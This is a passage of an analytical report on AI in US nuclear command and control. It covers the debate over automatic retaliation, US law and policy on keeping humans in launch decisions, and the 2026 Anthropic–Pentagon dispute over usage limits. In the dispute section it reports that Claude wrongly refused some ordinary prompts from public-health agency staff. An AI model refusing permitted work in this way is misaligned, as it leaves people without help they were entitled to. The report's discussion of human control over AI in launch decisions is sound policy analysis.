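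An automatic threat is also hard to take back. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver is more likely to swerve, but the first can no longer avoid a crash. Someone must be able to cancel the response in order to stop a mistake, but if the President could cancel it, the adversary might still hope for hesitation.

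According to RTVI's summary, Nathan Orlando's article in *Survival* draws on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and the capacity to reassess a situation, all of which depend on people. Orlando thinks AI copes badly with situations that depart from the expected pattern. Preset responses have the same weakness even without AI. Under the Furtherance orders of the 1960s, the United States would have struck China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked.

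Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a frightened President with six minutes to decide and no practice would not reconsider much either, and that a choice made calmly beforehand might be better. This is a fair argument about choosing targets, but it is weaker on whether to fire at all, because the President could not know months in advance whether a particular warning would be genuine or whether the other side would be calling to explain an accident.

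Orlando also sees a deterrent benefit in automation. He expects that no ban on AI launch decisions could be fully reliable, and that an attacker who suspected an automatic response would be more cautious. He still concludes that AI should not make launch decisions. If suspicion is enough to deter, a state can get some of this benefit without building an automatic launch system.

### Submarines, successors and the speed of new weapons

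Opponents of automation say that submarines at sea and the President's lawful successors already guarantee American retaliation. O'Brien would add mobile command posts and backup equipment, and would restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One so that a President could stay airborne longer. He also suggests sending American submarines to sea with letters of last resort, as Britain does. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States had planned extensively for an attack on its leaders, and that removing the human decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.

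O'Brien also disputes that new Russian weapons have changed much. The Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it would leave more time for a decision. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach STRATCOM's inland headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades. Lowther was not persuaded and pointed to cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses as further threats to the command system. O'Brien's reply also leaves out the hypersonic cruise missile behind the six-minute warning.

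Faster or stealthier weapons do not necessarily favour Lowther and McGiffin's design. Their system would respond to incoming weapons, so it would not respond to a cruise missile that no sensor detected. It would also have to wait for a second type of sensor to confirm an attack, or operate without one of the main protections against false alarms. A system like Perimeter, which responds to explosions and lost contact, would cope better with a surprise strike on the leadership.

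McGuire thinks the United States cannot count on hiding vessels as large as its missile submarines over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that he did not think the oceans were close to becoming transparent. If McGuire is right, an automatic command system could save the submarines' missiles only by firing them before an enemy sank the boats, which would again mean acting on a warning.

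### What each side has to assume

The dispute comes down to a comparison of two risks. Let a be the chance that an enemy would launch a deliberate first strike during a crisis, r the share of such strikes that an automatic system would prevent, and e the chance that the system would launch by mistake. Leaving aside any human mistakes it prevented, the system would make nuclear war less likely only if:

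a × r > e

Suppose the chance of a first strike was 1 percent and the system would deter half of those strikes. It would lower the chance of a first strike by half a percentage point, so the chance of a mistaken launch would have to stay below 0.5 percent. The shared errors in the earlier example, at about 3 percent, would be several times over that limit, while the independent errors would be well under it.

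Supporters of automatic retaliation need to show that an enemy might really attack, that it would do so because it expected to disable the command system, and that engineers could prove the error rate was low enough. Opponents need to refute only one of these claims, but if they rely on submarines and a leader's successors instead, they must show that both would survive and that the successors' order would reach the submarines.

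The value of r depends mainly on how vulnerable the command system is. If an enemy already expects American submarines to retaliate whatever happens in Washington, automation can add little. It could add more for a state with few weapons, one leader who controls everything and an enemy close by. Horowitz also predicts that states will be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI as they become more confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. He acknowledges that the evidence is still limited, but North Korea's clause fits his prediction.

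A state with a vulnerable command system may also have fewer satellites and radars to check a warning. The countries with the most to gain from automatic retaliation could therefore face the highest risk of launching by mistake.

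## United States law and policy on AI in nuclear decisions

The American promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches rests mostly on policy statements, which a President can change. Congress endorsed a version of the promise in the defence act for fiscal 2025. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a ban on using AI to decide on a launch, but the ban was still pending in early December.

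These texts largely agree about the moment of decision but differ over the steps before it, as in the following hypothetical case. NORAD might install a machine-learning model that uses satellite and radar tracks to assign a confidence level to each warning, such as "97 percent likely to be an attack". Watch officers would see the figure and report it in the conference with the President. The model could not send an order and would not recommend a response. But a wrong figure could make everyone in the conference almost sure of an attack that is not happening.

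### The promise about "informing and executing"

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop for all "actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plainly covers the NORAD model, whose only purpose is to help tell the President whether an attack is under way.

The terms "critical" and "in the loop" also leave room for argument. If officers have the direct radar displays as well and would normally reach a judgement without the model, the Pentagon could class the confidence level as one aid among several rather than as critical. "In the loop" is unclear because the review does not specify which actions a person must authorise. If the action is releasing the figure to other command posts, an officer would have to approve each figure before anyone else saw it, and could stop a bad one early. If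 the action is giving the President an assessment, a general could meet the requirement by reading the figure aloud during the conference, but might have nothing to compare it with.

According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Pentagon decided in 2012 that a human is in the loop when a weapon system needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. This older definition does not settle what the phrase means for a warning model, which has no targets to engage. The phrase came from the debate about weapons, and officials have since applied it to information without explaining what it requires there.

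In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the promise in its national report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The report committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions, but dropped the 2022 phrase "actions critical to". The change could broaden the promise, because officials could no longer exempt a tool by calling it uncritical. It could also loosen the promise, because the 2022 text covered each critical action, while the 2026 text might be satisfied by one person somewhere in the process of informing the President. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of the existing policy, which is probably what its drafters intended.

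Neither document contains an instruction for a watch officer. To turn the promise into a working rule, the Pentagon would have to specify who checks the confidence level, what they check it against, and which step the check must come before. It may have done so in a classified order, but there is no sign of one in the public statements.

### Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set defence policy and authorise spending. Section 1638 of the act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain principles, including "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

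A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a launch switch. Failing to object is not a positive action, so an arrangement with a human on the loop would not satisfy the principle. However, the clause applies only to execution, which begins after the President has decided. If the President orders retaliation because of a false 97 percent figure, and two officers in each launch control centre then turn their switches, every human action that the clause requires has taken place without anyone correcting the error.

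The clause may not exclude the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, in which software would authorise a response that the President had chosen in peacetime. If crews still had to turn their switches, a defender of the system could say that they were carrying out the President's decision. The better objection is that the President had decided only how to respond to an attack, and had left the software to determine whether one had occurred. Section 1638 does not clearly address that distinction.

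The section also uses "should", which expresses an expectation, rather than "shall" or "may not", which would impose a duty. The posture review makes a broader promise, but the executive can revise it alone. The section's narrow statement of policy is harder to undo because a President cannot repeal an act of Congress by memorandum.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The public text does not contain the word "nuclear", but its general requirements would still apply to the NORAD model because they cover every AI system that these bodies adopt.

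The memorandum requires such systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to perform in varied circumstances, including some that the designers did not intend. Both would be hard to demonstrate for a model that estimates the chance of a nuclear attack, because testers could use only simulated attacks. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which describes a human on the loop. A model that sent its figures automatically to every command post, while an officer watched and could issue a correction, would be controllable in this sense but would not be acceptable under the stricter reading of the 2022 promise.

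The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. This definition helps to rule out software holding a place in that chain, but it does little about software that only advises the people in it.

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's order on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. The framework published with that order in October 2024 had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a presidential nuclear decision. This prohibition made the 2022 promise a rule for agencies, and it lapsed when the order was rescinded. The broader policy may well have survived, since the administration had restated it only a month earlier and nothing in the memorandum contradicts it. But a program manager who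 wanted to cite a public prohibition on AI in this role would now have to use a statement to a treaty conference instead of a list of forbidden uses.

A classified annex might have restored the prohibition. The President ordered the annex within 90 days to deal with "sensitive national security issues", which could easily include nuclear command. He also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems by the same date, and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. By law, national security systems include those used for the command and control of military forces, so the governance policy should cover NC3. Apart from its rules for AI vendors, the memorandum leaves most of the substance to these follow-up documents.

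It is also an internal management tool. Its final section states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If an agency ignored it, the remedy would have to come from superiors, inspectors or Congress.

### Directive 3000.09 and its missing update

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is the Department of Defense's main policy on such systems. Under its scope clause, the 2023 version applies to the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The NORAD model is not a weapon, so it would probably fall outside the directive, even though people often cite the directive as the rule that keeps humans in control.

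The directive would treat the NORAD model differently from missile-defence software that performs a similar task. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, described a space-based interceptor planned for Golden Dome that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The interceptor's software would have to determine almost at once whether a detected object was a hostile missile, and the NORAD model would make a similar determination from similar data. The directive would apply to the interceptor because its software controls a weapon, but not to the model, because it informs a person, even though that person might order a nuclear strike.

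Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must generally approve a new autonomous weapon covered by the directive before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before the forces receive it. The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though the Pentagon has never clearly defined the phrase.

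At a Senate hearing, Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael whether the rules had kept pace with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing lessons from the war with Iran and the need for drones that could hunt mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Seventeen days later, NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time since 2012.

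The update was due on 3 September 2026, but no public report of its release had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the new text without publishing it. Either way, the 2023 directive is the latest public version. It is unknown whether the update contains anything on nuclear systems.

The answer could depend on how autonomous weapons are defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions and observes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS, a Washington research centre, makes a more ambitious proposal to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Applied to nuclear forces, that approach could bring software for choosing targets under the directive's reviews. An attack-warning model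 would still be a doubtful case, because its output might lead to a strike, a telephone call or no action.

Other rules that were not written for AI may apply to the NORAD model. Equipment and software for nuclear missions can require nuclear certification, a formal finding that they meet the safety and control standards for those missions. But certification standards from an earlier generation of software may be of little help in deciding whether officers should believe a figure that nobody can calibrate, which is the most important question here.

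### How well the Pentagon follows its own guidance

In October 2026 GAO, the congressional audit office, published a review of the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. The department set out the tenets in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they are in "a memo", not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

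GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, for uses such as identifying targets and processing surveillance data. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Uncertainty about monitoring would be serious for a warning model, because its errors might show up only as a change in its false alarm rate.

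Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and nuclear units may be stricter than the average software office. These caveats apply less to the staffing figures. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

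Representative Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of senior officials but often lacked clarity about "who is responsible for what". The promise about informing and executing has the same problem, because it names no official who must keep it.

### The Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and Republican Representative Ken Buck introduced a bill to prevent AI from controlling the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The bill did not become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee later included a similar prohibition in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026.

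According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee took most of its AI language from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted that language into the base text, so the ban did not divide the committee along party lines. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, which may have made the limits easier to accept.

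The ban would be the clearest American rule so far against an automatic launch system. Lowther and McGiffin might still argue that the President had made the decision months earlier, but it would be hard to deny that the software's choice of when to launch was a decision to initiate the launch.

The NORAD model would almost certainly remain lawful, because a confidence level is not a launch decision. A possible exception is if a President ordered the forces in advance to retaliate whenever the figure passed 95 percent, because the model would then in effect decide. Without such an order, the ban would not apply even if the President relied on the figure completely. The committee chose wording that protects the formal decision, whereas the 2022 promise was at least an attempt to protect the information behind it.

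Other parts of the draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" somewhat more specific. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene, stop them and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would make the existing Pentagon review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. These rules concern the use of force, and they probably would not cover a tool whose only output is a number on a warning display.

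The draft would give testing duties to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether military equipment works in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that record covered warning tools, investigators could look for patterns such as two feeds that repeatedly produced false alarms together.

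### Senator Gillibrand's broader bill

On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It is one of several Democratic bills from that period, along with proposals from Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, which used a different text as its model.

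The bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for selecting nuclear targets or for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The targeting ban goes well beyond the committee's draft. Suppose a planner at STRATCOM asks a model to rank 200 possible targets and adopts its first 50 after a quick review. The bill would probably forbid this even though a person approved the list, because the Pentagon would still have used AI to select targets. Some of the decision support tools that General Cotton wanted could become illegal, depending on whether they helped to choose targets or only worked out how to reach them.

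"Execution" could also cover a lot. The prohibition could block Neuman's proposal for AI to route launch orders, since sending an order is part of carrying it out. It might even cover the older software that composes emergency action messages. Both the bill and NSPM-11 use a definition from federal law under which AI includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and a lawyer could argue that some rule-based software fits it. The prohibition does not mention the decision to launch, which is the only thing the committee's draft covers. A separate clause of S. 4656 fills most of this gap by barring AI from replacing "accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force.

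The NORAD model does not select targets or launch weapons, so the prohibition would not apply to it. The bill also explicitly allows the Pentagon to use AI for force protection, to warn of specific and credible threats to its people and installations. The bill's approval rules fit the model better, because they would apply to "high-consequence" uses of AI, and the definition of that term refers to any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications.

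The definition may not cover every NC3 use, because it applies to uses that the Secretary of Defense designates as high-consequence. A later section lists the categories that the Secretary must designate. The list includes nuclear targeting and launch execution, both of which another part of the bill prohibits, but not NC3 as a whole. A lawyer could argue that the definition shows Congress meant to include all NC3 uses. An official who wanted to avoid the process could reply that the Secretary had never designated attack warning. Adding NC3 to the mandatory list would remove the doubt.

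If the NORAD model did count, it could not enter service until a senior official determined in writing that it met the bill's requirements. That official could not rank below an under secretary of defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before signing, the official would have to make sure that the Pentagon had, as appropriate:

- tested the model realistically, including against an adversary's interference where feasible
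- completed a legal and policy review
- documented its purpose, assumptions, limits and ways of failing
- written procedures for overriding it and for working without it
- arranged training, record-keeping and continuous monitoring

The Secretary would also have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees at least 15 days before the first operational use of that category of AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could instead notify them up to 48 hours after that use. The notice would identify the people accountable for the system, who would need the practical ability to pause or override it.

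These requirements would have exposed several weaknesses in the 1980 warning system, when NORAD's staff could not see the messages they were sending and a test format could be mistaken for a real attack. But accountable officials would be entitled to the information they needed to understand an important output only "to the extent technically feasible", which for an opaque model might be very little. The bill also does not expressly require an under secretary to reapprove the model after the supplier retrains it. Monitoring might catch a change in the model's behaviour, but the under secretary would have approved only the earlier version.

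The table compares the public texts as of early December 2026. The entries on the NORAD model are interpretations, because no court or agency has ruled on such a case.

| Text | Status | Does it reach the model's confidence level? | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy, reaffirmed in substance | Yes, through "informing", if the figure is "critical" | Nobody named |
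| 2026 treaty conference report | Policy | Yes, through "informing" | Nobody named |
| Section 1638 | Law | Not through its clause on human action, which covers execution | Nobody named |
| NSPM-11, public text | In force | Only through general standards such as reliability | Nobody named for nuclear uses |
| Directive 3000.09 of 2023 | Latest public version | Probably not, because the model is not a weapon | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman, for autonomous weapons |
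| Senate committee draft | Pending | No, unless the figure triggers a launch | No approval possible for an AI launch decision |
| S. 4656 | Pending | Perhaps, if the Secretary designates the use | An under secretary, the Vice Chairman or someone more senior |

### Where the fiscal 2027 defence act stands

The Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions can become law only if the House and Senate agree on a final defence act and the President signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the act on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The AI provisions MeriTalk highlights would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, and speed up approval of new models for the Pentagon's networks. The two committees' versions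 therefore overlap somewhat on recording failures.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the House as more favourable to industry and innovation and the Senate as sometimes more rigid. That difference might matter if anyone tried to add S. 4656's approval rules. It should matter less for a narrow ban on something the Pentagon says it does not intend to do.

Negotiations on the act were still open in the autumn. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon was still working with lawmakers on powers for a proposed autonomous warfare command, and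 that the chairman of the House committee had signalled difficulties. No agreed text on AI and nuclear launch was public by then. Negotiators could keep the Senate's ban, narrow it, drop it, or move it into the explanatory statement that accompanies the act, where it would guide the Pentagon but not bind it.

### Whether Congress should legislate

The constitutional objection to a statute is that it would limit the President's power as commander in chief. This objection is weaker against a ban on AI launch decisions than against bills on first use, because the ban would leave the President free to order any strike, at any time, for any reason. It would regulate a tool, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to decide what they may spend money on. The objection is somewhat stronger when a President wants an automatic system because an enemy might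 destroy the government. Eisenhower gave commanders authority in advance for roughly that reason, and a ban would stop a later President from giving similar authority to software. Whether that is a defect of the ban or its main purpose depends on the arguments about automatic retaliation. The constitutional objection applies more strongly to S. 4656's limit on targeting, since it would govern how the President's staff prepare the options.

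A more practical objection is that a statute would duplicate existing policy, since successive administrations have promised human control and STRATCOM's commanders have said they want nothing else. But in June 2026 one sentence in NSPM-11 removed a published prohibition, and the public cannot tell whether anything replaced it. A President would need a vote of Congress to undo a statute. However, the committee's draft would duplicate only part of the policy, because it has no equivalent of the word "informing". Officials under pressure to move quickly might treat the launch decision as the only part that Congress cared about. A short clause stating that the ban does not weaken the broader promise would reduce that risk.

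Critics can also argue that the terms are too vague to enforce. A determined official can interpret "human in the loop", "critical" and "appropriate" to get the answer they want, and courts rarely hear cases about classified systems that would let them settle the meaning. This is a good argument against copying the policy statements into law unchanged. It is weaker against a rule that names an official, requires a signature and lists the tests that must come first, because a congressional committee can check whether the signature exists. Even so, such a rule cannot guarantee that the official understood the model.

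Precise rules go out of date, and amending a statute is slow. Michael told senators that he expected policies on autonomy to change more often than in the past. Detailed testing standards written for the models of 2026 could be obsolete in two years. A ban on AI deciding to launch should last longer, because the case for it depends on who ought to bear that responsibility and only partly on how well the software performs. Congress could put the ban and the duty to obtain approval into law and leave the testing methods to a directive that the Pentagon must review every year.

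Under that division, Congress would still have to choose which uses need approval. A workable rule might cover any AI output that could change an attack assessment, a nuclear option or the time allowed for a decision. Officials would still disagree about some tools, but the rule would clearly cover a confidence level on an attack warning. A list that started at the launch decision would leave out the NORAD model, while one that covered everything that informs the President could include weather forecasts and spelling checkers, and senior officials would soon be approving uses they had no time to review.

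## What AI companies allow the military to ask of their models

A company that supplies an AI model may restrict uses that the law doesn't prohibit. The Department of Defense buys large language models from a few private companies. In 2026 it had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over who should set the limits on military use. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, not nuclear launch, but the lawsuits that followed produced a detailed public account of how much control a supplier keeps over a model on a classified network. A language model would have to run on such a network to analyse most launch-relevant data.

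### What a supplier can control on a classified network

A supplier can publish a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, or write a restriction into a contract so that a breach has legal consequences. It can add a technical safeguard, which is separate software that checks prompts and answers and may block some of them. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also control access and updates, for example by suspending an account or changing how the next version behaves.

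In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how these limits worked for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users. The table follows her account, which rests largely on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. The entry on refusals is an inference from her account.

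| Limit | On a classified network |
|---|---|
| Usage policy and contract | Binding on paper, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts or enforce the policy technically |
| Technical safeguard | Scores prompts for risk, but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Trained refusals | Still work, because they are part of the model |
| Access | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is deployed |
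| Updates | Anthropic trains each new version, but the Pentagon and cloud providers test it before approving it |

An officer who broke Anthropic's usage policy would get an answer unless the model refused, and Anthropic would probably never find out. Enforcement depends on the customer's own lawyers and supervisors.

Trained refusals can also stop work that the supplier never meant to prevent. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A similar refusal during a warning shift could do much more harm.

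Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1 request in 1,000 and a watch team makes 50 requests during a crisis. The chance of at least one refusal is about 5 percent. If the next version refuses 1 in 100, the chance rises to about 40 percent. Testers could check for such a change before the new version entered service. If they tried 3,000 requests and got no refusals, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. But refusals tend to cluster around sensitive subjects such as nuclear attack, so the test requests would have to resemble what officers would ask in a crisis.

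### How the dispute began

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

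In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

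Relations had also suffered over the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, a data analysis company. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the raid. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode made him wonder whether Anthropic might disable its software.

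### The missile-attack question

Both sides agree that they discussed missile defence, but their accounts conflict. Albergotti (2026) dates the conversation to early December 2025 in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a report for the news site Semafor. Michael reportedly asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and the company's models could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

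The Washington Post's version, which The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, dates the meeting to January 2026 and describes a hypothetical attack with a single intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official described Amodei's answer as an offer to work something out if the Pentagon called.

Anthropic called the claim "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language it had proposed would have let its models support missile defence.

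Michael's sworn statement supports the December date. He described a contract meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the company's red lines. He does not mention a missile in the passage that Judge Lin quotes. Anthropic may have suggested phone calls as a general way of handling exceptions while also offering a standing exemption for missile defence. That is a guess, but it would explain why both sides are so sure of their versions, since each could be remembering part of the truth.

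The call would have been a request for permission under the contract. Anthropic could not block Claude Gov once it was deployed, so officers facing an attack could have used the model first and argued about the contract later, unless the model refused. Neither news report explains how a language model would help to shoot down a missile.

The story concerns missile defence, not nuclear launch. Missile defence destroys an incoming weapon, usually with a non-nuclear interceptor, and Anthropic says it would support that. Neither account describes Michael asking whether Claude could decide to retaliate. A senior defence official told the Post that the Pentagon would keep a "human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" and was not considering giving the decision to AI.

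Missile defence and attack assessment can use the same tracking data, so an exemption for missile defence could expose a model to launch-relevant data even if nobody used the model to plan a nuclear response.

### The ultimatum and the measures against Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that the two threats were contradictory, because together they implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

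Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed a formal designation on 3 March.

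The order also affected the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. The agency told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company. The court did not specify what that work was. US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

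By September the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude on its classified systems, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". The switch to another supplier had taken more than six months, so a unit that relied on one model for warning or planning could not expect to replace it during a crisis.

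### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the designation under this section was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

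The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its reasoning that financial harm to one company was "relatively contained", while suspension would involve judges in how the military obtained AI during a war.

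The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on the company's power to shape each new version through training, and wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that were never updated.

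The majority also took into account evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The refusals apparently occurred in the public health episode, in which Judge Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to involve deception, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, the law does not apply to a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

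Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently. The California injunction still blocks the designation under section 3252, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the 2018 act, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

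Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. No decision on the request had been reported by then.

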